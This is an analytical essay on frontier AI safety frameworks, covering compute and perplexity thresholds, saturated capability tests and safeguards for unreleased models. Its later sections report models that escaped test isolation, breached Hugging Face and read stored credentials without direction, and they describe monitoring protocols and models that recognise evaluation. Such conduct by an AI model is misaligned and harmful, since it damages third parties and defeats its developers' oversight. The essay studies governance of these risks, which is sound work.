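These pairs show that pretraining, the stage on which regulators based their assumptions, explains little of the improvement. They do not show exactly how many operations the gains required, because loss is not the same as compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also suggests that pretraining played a limited role. The best score on Epoch's own capability index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

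Distillation may be the most awkward case for a compute line. A developer trains a weaker model on worked answers written by a stronger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model this way, with about 800,000 examples. The distilled model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems on a hard school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek gave the same base model extensive reinforcement learning instead, it solved 47 per cent. Alibaba had pretrained the base model on about 18 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took some 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the European line. Distillation added very little to that total.

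Some rules do address this. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, though not obviously the far larger amount that went into training the teacher. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. The governor signed it that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The Preparedness Framework applies to distilled models that turn out unexpectedly capable, which is sensible, but it leaves OpenAI to notice the surprise. (Outsiders can also use distillation to copy a company's model, which raises separate problems for safeguards.)

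Developers can also improve what a model can do without changing the model, by building better software around it. This software, usually called scaffolding, lets the model use tools, check its work and try again. In May 2025 Google DeepMind put existing Gemini models inside a program that proposed algorithms, tested them and refined the best ones over many rounds. This system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969. The result was partly due to inference compute, because the system made a great many attempts. In practice, developers usually combine scaffolding with more inference compute, and neither adds to the training compute total.

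### What three years of better methods can do

Algorithmic progress wears down a fixed line even if nobody uses any of these other routes. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability after t years is then:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

If a model needed 10^26 operations at the start and g is 3, a developer could match it three years later with 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. That is well under the European line and less than a twenty-fifth of the Californian one. The result depends heavily on g:

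| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Years until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.3 |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 |
| 4× | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 |
| 10× | 1 × 10^23 | 1.0 |

If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of more than about 2.15 a year, then within three years developers could match a model trained at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP while staying below the EU's threshold of 10^25. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Across that range, matching the model after three years would take between about 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is uncertain whether the EU threshold would still apply.

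The rate may also have risen since. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

This arithmetic is less alarming for the newest models than for older levels of ability. Leading developers use efficiency gains to build stronger models, and they keep buying more chips, so their best systems are likely to stay above the compute thresholds. But if a model was dangerous when it took 10^26 operations to train, a much smaller company could build an equally capable one with less compute a few years later, without legally becoming a frontier developer. That company might have no safety framework at all.

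### Why compute is still worth counting

Training compute is still useful for deciding whom to look at first. Almost all AI projects use far fewer than 10^25 operations, so a threshold there spares universities and small firms expensive tests that would nearly always find nothing. The number of operations is also mostly a matter of record, whereas a company can argue for months about whether a model "significantly" helps a novice.

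The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that capability thresholds are an indirect proxy for risk, but considers them more directly linked to it than compute. This is a good reason to base a model's safeguards on test results. Compute can still be used to choose which of many thousands of models to test, and it works tolerably well for that if the threshold is low enough and is adjusted over time. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies not yet at the frontier, combines capability tests with compute. Under this framework, a company regularly tests its best models against deliberately cautious score thresholds and uses scaling laws to forecast how much training compute would take a model past them.

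Lawmakers also left some flexibility in the thresholds. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 if other evidence warrants it, and can change the figure. SB 53 directs a state agency to review its definitions every year from 2027. Given the table above, leaving the number unchanged for three years would amount to a strong assumption about algorithmic progress, even if unstated.

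Another option is to count more kinds of compute. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting all the compute a company spends on making AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. This would make it harder to evade a limit by moving effort from pretraining to another stage. But the limit would measure a company's effort over time, so it would not identify which model had become dangerous, and the same amount of compute would still produce more capable models each year as methods improved.

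### Would perplexity work better?

OpenAI has suggested a different index. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and "inform shared safety standards". Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The average over n tokens gives the log-perplexity, L:

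L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(actual next token)

Perplexity is e^L, and lower values of both are better. When researchers measure L on a model that has just finished pretraining, they also call it pretraining loss, which is the quantity in Kaplan's comparison.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for that model. That seems a small change for such a large difference in ability, which is one reason it's hard to predict what a model with a particular score will be able to do.

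Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) describe the data behind the proposal in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 OpenAI models tested on the same held-out text from the company's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent pace, a developer starting from 0.76 would reach that range in five or six months.

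OpenAI has not yet turned this into a trigger. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, it calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that perplexity would be one of several measures for judging when a model had reached a limit, and that OpenAI specified neither the first limit nor the evidence needed to pass it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a first draft, but a threshold cannot require anyone to stop if it has no number.

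The table shows how each index would respond to the routes described above if developers agreed on a number and measured perplexity at the end of pretraining.

| Source of greater ability | Training operations | Base model's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining run | Rise | Falls |
| Better pretraining methods | No change | Falls |
| Reinforcement learning | Rise, sometimes only slightly | No change |
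| More inference compute | No change | No change |
| Distillation after pretraining | Barely rise | No change |
| Better tools and scaffolding | No change | No change |

Perplexity has the large advantage of reflecting better pretraining methods without anyone having to estimate algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency gains that weaken a 10^26 compute threshold would therefore not weaken a perplexity limit in the same way. The METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

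Perplexity is no better at tracking the other routes, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model's step-by-step reasoning does not reduce its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that the company's perplexity scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though reasoning models arrived in between. A trigger based on perplexity could have failed to fire for most of that period.

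Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models improve when their perplexity stays the same. Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to fit a line that predicted a model's score on Epoch's capability index from its base perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

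Ivanov hedges that "if" because closed models may behave differently. The cap may also achieve less than this, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more people and chips into everything else. Kaplan raises the same concern in a post and, according to oaoage, warns there that a shift towards reinforcement learning could be more dangerous than the progress the cap prevented.

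Perplexity is also easier to manipulate than a count of operations. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. That example is unrealistic, but Kaplan notes that ordinary choices about training and formatting can also change the score. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026) reports Pachocki's reasonable reply that standard benchmarks are also open to interpretation and gaming.

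Even an honestly reported perplexity score can mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because confidence in correct answers also lowers perplexity. On a series of yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time and nearly certain whenever it is right can have lower perplexity than a hesitant model that is right 90 per cent of the time.

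The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact, and critics have noted that testing on code makes recent models look better because their training included more of it. This complaint about OpenAI's data looks weaker since Ivanov repeated the analysis with code, web text and a mixture of other material, and found that the choice of text made little difference to the result.

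A developer could use a compute threshold to decide which training runs need attention, and treat unexpectedly low perplexity as a warning that a run has produced a more capable model than its size suggested. Neither measure would be enough to show that a model is safe, because reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better tools could still make it dangerous later. Anthropic instead proposes tracking several things: overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that the frameworks describe, but a developer can measure them only by testing the finished model, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

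## What happens when tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold?

The main triggers at most companies now depend on tests of what a finished model can do. Testers can't measure a dangerous ability directly, because that would mean letting a novice try to make a pathogen with the model's help. They use a safer proxy instead, and people at the company decide what the result means.

For OpenAI's biology tests, specialists write tasks that divide the making of a biological weapon into five stages and check whether the model can supply the sensitive knowledge each stage requires, such as how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, testers then try to elicit the model's full ability by using its most powerful settings, the best available scaffolding, and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If the company plans to publish the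 model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training), testers should also give it extra training on the task, since an attacker could do the same.

The testers compare the score with an "indicative threshold", a level OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the company's internal advisory group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to find the limits of what the model can do.

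This procedure gives high scores more scrutiny than low ones. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may decide that the model is below the line and recommend nothing further. That saves effort when the tests are good. But if the testers got less out of the model than an attacker would, nobody catches the error, because the resulting low score doesn't prompt another check.

### How far below the threshold is far enough?

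A low score has to remain a safe guide until the next test. Suppose a company measures ability in points. T is the level at which a model becomes dangerous, and S is the latest model's score. G is the ability the company's models will gain before the next test, and U is the amount by which today's test understates the model. True ability today is S + U, and just before the next test it will be S + U + G. That sum must still be below T, so:

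T − S > G + U

The left side is the margin below the threshold. In the examples that follow, danger begins at 100 and the model scores 70, so the margin is 30.

| Situation | G | U | G + U | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains of 3 points a month, tests every 6 months | 18 | 8 | 26 | Yes |
| Gains speed up to 5 points a month | 30 | 8 | 38 | No |
| Gains of 5 points a month, tests every 4 months | 20 | 8 | 28 | Yes |
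| As in the first row, but with weaker elicitation | 18 | 15 | 33 | No |
| As in the first row, but safeguards take 2 months to build | 24 | 8 | 32 | No |

The last row includes eight months of progress instead of six, because a trigger that is met only when a model becomes dangerous comes too late if the safeguards don't exist yet.

A company knows S and can forecast G from its recent progress. U is much harder to estimate because testers don't know which abilities they missed.

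Anthropic's first policy required tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level, and it required a new round of tests after every fourfold rise. This buffer is large enough only if 6 > 4 × U, where U is the gain from better elicitation, expressed as a multiple of effective compute. U must therefore stay below 1.5, so the buffer would fail if better elicitation could add as much ability as a 50 per cent rise in effective compute. At the ninefold annual growth that Anthropic now uses as its example of a normal year, such a rise takes about ten weeks.

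In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some of its tests also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. It dropped the sixfold figure and a rule about spending 1 per cent of compute on elicitation, and asked testers to match the effort they would expect from an adversary.

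It was reasonable to give up a number that nobody could defend. But the inequality applies whether or not a company puts numbers in it, and a company waiting to release a model can more easily skew an informal guess at G and U. Anthropic defended the decision by saying that abilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

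### Tests that every new model passes

The calculation also fails if S is no longer informative. This happens when a test saturates, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that a better model can't score much higher. The score then gives only a minimum for the model's ability, and U could be almost anything.

In early 2026, the lower version of Anthropic's threshold for automated research described a model that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it. The company added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and requires assessments "more subjective than we would like".

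METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, so its case rested on other evidence, including a survey of whether its employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

METR's original review concluded that the survey was weak evidence. The sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

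METR eventually agreed, based on its own tests of the model since the release and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field of research. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but evidence of this kind is available only after a model goes into use, and a trigger needs it before then.

The tests were even less informative about Anthropic's next models. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this April 2026 model beat the best human performance on every automated research task in the suite. Anthropic still judged that the model couldn't replace the company's researchers, especially the senior ones, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

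By the summer Anthropic was comparing models directly with its employees. It described Mythos 5 as "well below the capability level of our human engineers", and in July it wrote that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers. In August, after six months of falling confidence, it still said that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, though SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's clearest tests no longer registered gains in ability.

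Even tests on which models have not yet reached the maximum score may rank them in the wrong order. On a task in the research suite that involves making low-level code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, achieved 252-fold. Anthropic also has a newer measure of how well a model can stand in for its researchers. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent on it, while Mythos 5, which Anthropic had called the most capable model it had ever trained, scored 50.3. An internal model known as Model 2 scored 62.8. Mythos 5 may be worse at research than the model before it. If it isn't, the measure can be off by at least 4.5 points, and it would be unwise to rely on a margin of about that size.

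Anthropic acknowledges in its February and August risk reports that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which further limits what a reassuring result can prove.

When a test stops working, a company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. Since May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. As The Next Web points out, Anthropic reported in August that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The models might well have crossed the old one. Anthropic said in May that the change would make the threshold match the real danger more closely, and it may. Mowshowitz now expects leading companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously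 risky model as though it had crossed even if it hasn't. Mowshowitz approves of most of their recent decisions, but wants companies to need much stronger reasons than usual to change a rule that a model is about to trigger.

### Astra, from doubt to a finding

OpenAI had similar doubts about hacking when it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It was relying on a few days of test results and expert opinion, and nobody had yet shown that the model could do what the Critical definition describes. Besides tightening its controls, OpenAI planned further tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

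OpenAI took another 25 days to announce a firm finding, and a standard benchmark could not have settled the matter. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the test's material during training. It built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and needed much less text to do it. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

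Human experts then led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to get from an ordinary user account to full control. These results and the benchmarks led to the Critical designation of 1 September.

Tests like these are much better at confirming an ability than at excluding one. One successful attack shows that a model can carry it out, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers haven't found the right approach. If Astra had failed, OpenAI would have had less to worry about but might still have been unable to rule out Critical ability. The positive finding also required judgement, because the Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems and the examples OpenAI published involve browser software and one operating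 system.

### Acting on doubt

The usual trigger requires safeguards once a company has evidence that a model is above the threshold. A "cannot rule out" standard requires them unless the company has good evidence that the model is below it. Suppose a model scores 70 against a threshold of 100, and its testers think the score may understate its ability by up to 40 points. Because its true ability could be anywhere from 70 to 110, the stricter standard requires safeguards, but the usual trigger does not.

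The two standards also give companies different incentives. If a company has to act only on proof of danger, it saves money by testing carelessly, because it won't have to guard against abilities it never found. If it has to act even when there is only doubt, it can save money by testing well and showing that a model is harmless. I think this is the best argument for the stricter standard.

Before Astra, in May 2025, Anthropic switched on stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed those protections. A month later, OpenAI described how it was strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology.

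Doubt about Astra led OpenAI to spend more computing power on monitoring and delayed some of its work. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone at the company ran Astra with tools, not only in training and tests. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, so a job that needs 1,000 hours on a chip needs roughly another 200 for monitoring. Many Astra training and testing jobs had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI did not restart its large reinforcement learning run until 28 August, though doubt about Astra was only part of the reason.

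OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop users' legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through OpenAI's programming interface simply stops. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent some businesses and agencies from fixing their own weaknesses. This is a drawback for safety, because attackers with other tools can still exploit those weaknesses.

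It is harder to decide how much doubt is enough to require precautions. A company can rule out almost nothing in the literal sense, and OpenAI has not said how low a probability must be to count as "ruled out". A rough calculation shows why a stated probability would help. If precautions cost $500 million and would reliably prevent a $200 billion disaster, roughly where OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins, they are worth paying for once the chance of that disaster exceeds 0.5 / 200, or 0.25 per cent. The $500 million is invented, but any plausible cost leads to a low probability. The company has a reason to prefer a higher threshold because it would pay for the precautions, while other people would suffer most of the disaster.

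As tests saturate, nearly every new model may also set off the trigger because developers can't show that it is below the threshold. The trigger then no longer helps anyone decide which models need more care. Anthropic accepted a less demanding version of this outcome in late 2025, when it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Writing a report each time is manageable, but if each release also meant extra monitoring and paused training runs, staff would be under pressure to conclude that they no longer doubted the model was below the threshold.

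### What current frameworks do with an unclear result

OpenAI's framework has the most explicit instructions. The advisory group can order a deep dive, and the company must start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal decision. A model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development. If a model may be deliberately underperforming, one potential response is to assume a cautious upper bound on its ability. But the duty to halt development is tied to the Critical level itself, and the framework doesn't specify how likely it must be that a model is Critical before that duty applies. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra appears to have reached that level before the update. The safety documentation that the company proposed in September would favor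 caution when there is doubt, because a developer without a convincing argument would have to stop its training run.

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, so an uninformative test counted against the model. In the current version, Anthropic writes that it can't give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that all frontier developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and a saturated test would weaken that argument. The policy's firm commitment, however, is that Anthropic will publish its reasoning in a risk report. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then decide whether the assessment is good enough.

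Anthropic can therefore express doubt publicly without having to change its plans. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also had no plan to release Model 2, but *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company was not slowing development broadly.

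The other three companies' 2025 frameworks give less guidance. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests are meant to give a warning before a model reaches a critical level, which leaves some margin for G and U. But once a model triggers the warning, the same tests may not show how far it is from that level. When test results are unclear, Meta's framework leaves more of the decision to the company's judgement. xAI relies on benchmarks, which always produce a score, so a model can meet the company's misuse criterion even if the questions have become a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get out of it.

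## Can a model do serious harm before it is released?

A model that can work for hours or days with tools and a network connection may cause serious harm before release, without anyone asking it to. Developers run most of their safety tests before release, but for years they needed most of their safeguards only at release. This made sense when the main worry was a criminal or terrorist asking a model for help, because developers could leave the filters off while only they could use the model. If a model can do serious harm without an outside user, its developer needs safeguards while the model is still internal.

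### What OpenAI's framework required before release

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework mostly follows the older reasoning. Apart from security controls, it requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach its High capability threshold, and during development only for those that reach Critical.

Some parts of the framework do apply before release. High cyber ability calls for safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", which OpenAI does not define. The framework also covers important agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. And if OpenAI forecasts that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it will choose a point before release to assess the model.

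OpenAI had described the danger in its entry for High cyber ability, which covers models that can work for long periods without direction and get past monitoring or sandboxing (the isolation of a model from other computers). Such models, OpenAI wrote, "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". But it put long-range autonomy on its list of abilities to study further, where the potential response is an extra report on safeguards.

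Testing makes the problem worse because testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses. The model may therefore be under the fewest restraints while it is being tested to determine which restraints it needs.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models, with their safeguards reduced, could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls isolating them from the internet, compromised parts of the company's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

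GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but an internal research model of comparable scale was mainly responsible. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called this model a research prototype "never intended for public release", so safeguards triggered by release would never have applied to it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI said in July that the models also got into four accounts on four other online services. The company found no effect on its customers' data. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries, and the known damage is far below what OpenAI's framework counts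 as severe harm.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw models reach the internet without permission | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity by the models | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
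| 4–5 July | The models' activity caused an outage in an internal service | The security team fixed the faults it knew about, and cyber tests resumed |
| 10–12 July | The models broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without naming OpenAI | OpenAI had not yet connected it to its own tests |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
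| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its models to the attack | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public |

The models first ran code on Hugging Face's servers two weeks after the June alert and eight days before the alert that finally led OpenAI to act. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

Two accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack, but in both, the victim, Hugging Face, noticed it first. OpenAI said in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against the company in November, states that, according to OpenAI, the company became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

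California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). No court has tested these claims. In late July, OpenAI said it had found a few other cases of models using exposed credentials, but nothing as serious as the attack on Hugging Face. The state's and OpenAI's accounts could both be accurate if most of the alleged escapes were minor.

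### Which rules applied to these models?

OpenAI confirmed in August that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical, for cyber ability. Its published accounts of the incident give no rating for the research model, which it described in July as even more capable than Sol. OpenAI made its first Critical designation in September, for Astra, which had no part in the attack. It had therefore not formally rated the research model Critical when the tests took place.

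If the research model was also at High, the framework clearly required security controls during the model's development. It would have required safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, which OpenAI never planned. It required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, but OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment, however many copies of the model take part. According to California's complaint, hundreds of agents took part in the attack.

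If its models had reached the Critical level, OpenAI would have had to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts thought the attack on Hugging Face showed the models had reached that level. Their view has some support, because the models used previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems, and nobody had directed the attack. But the Critical definition refers to hardened targets, and it is debatable whether Hugging Face was one. To get in, the models also used credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet.

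OpenAI needs Critical safeguards in place while it develops a Critical model, but it may have to test the model during development to learn that it is Critical. The framework has extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and these help if the forecast is right. But if a model turns out to be more capable than expected, the test itself could be the first dangerous event.

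### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could resume. This was in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning.

In its August post on pacing development, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored all training and other runs in which models used tools. It had concentrated on models in internal use and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. Its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on the July tests.

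OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The trigger depends on what the model can do and what it has access to, so it applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That is a better default than in June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Even so, a model could keep working for an hour after the system first detects a problem.

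Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing that work requires, though this varies a lot between types of work. At that rate, a company already using all its chips can do only 1 / 1.2, or 83 per cent, as much monitored work as before. A rich company can tolerate losing a sixth of that work, but the loss gives it a continuing reason to define "monitored work" narrowly, especially if its competitors don't have the same overhead.

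EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the safeguards that OpenAI described in November for research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one of these stages to the next. During research, models train without live internet access, and monitors track all activity by the most capable ones. If one of them reaches the internet, the system automatically pauses the work. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Before employees use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions.

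Employees can then give the model access to the internet and company systems, so the second stage still carries risk. But internal use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use it again. A ban on internal use before release would have prevented those failures inside the company, but it might have left customers to discover them.

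These rules are stricter than the 2025 framework, but most of them appear only in company posts. Until OpenAI publishes its revised framework, it could relax many of the rules without changing its main safety policy.

### How other rules treat internal use

Anthropic's policy covers internal use more fully. It sets a threshold for sabotage and requires the company to analyse an internal model within 30 days if it finds the model much riskier than those it has already covered.

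Anthropic's August risk report also covered the unreleased Model 2. According to Axios, the company was using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had seen a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. If the company reported only on released models, the public might never have heard of this one. But the model was already in heavy use when the report came out, and disclosing a model does not limit what it can do. Developers can also train later models on data that an unreleased model generates, which may pass on its flaws.

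In August Anthropic said its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That confidence is hard to share, because in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during tests before deployment. OpenAI's incident was unusually large, but other companies had made the same assumption about testing.

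Google DeepMind's 2025 framework applies safety case reviews to general release. It extends them to large-scale internal deployment only for models that reach its thresholds for automated AI research. Dangerous hacking ability alone would not trigger this internal review, and a short series of tests might not count as large-scale deployment anyway.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. However, the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control of a model is reportable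 only if someone dies or is injured. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face may well have fallen outside all of these definitions. The caption of California's complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

A bill in Congress has a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the incident, which they cited as an example. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft requires developers to report only dangerous events that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That would exclude the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during structured testing.

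### Was this just a security failure?

One could reply that the framework was sound and OpenAI ran its tests badly. The isolation had flaws, staff misjudged the warnings, and the company left good safeguards switched off. OpenAI has published evidence that fits this view. According to Axios, its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. When OpenAI tested a model with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

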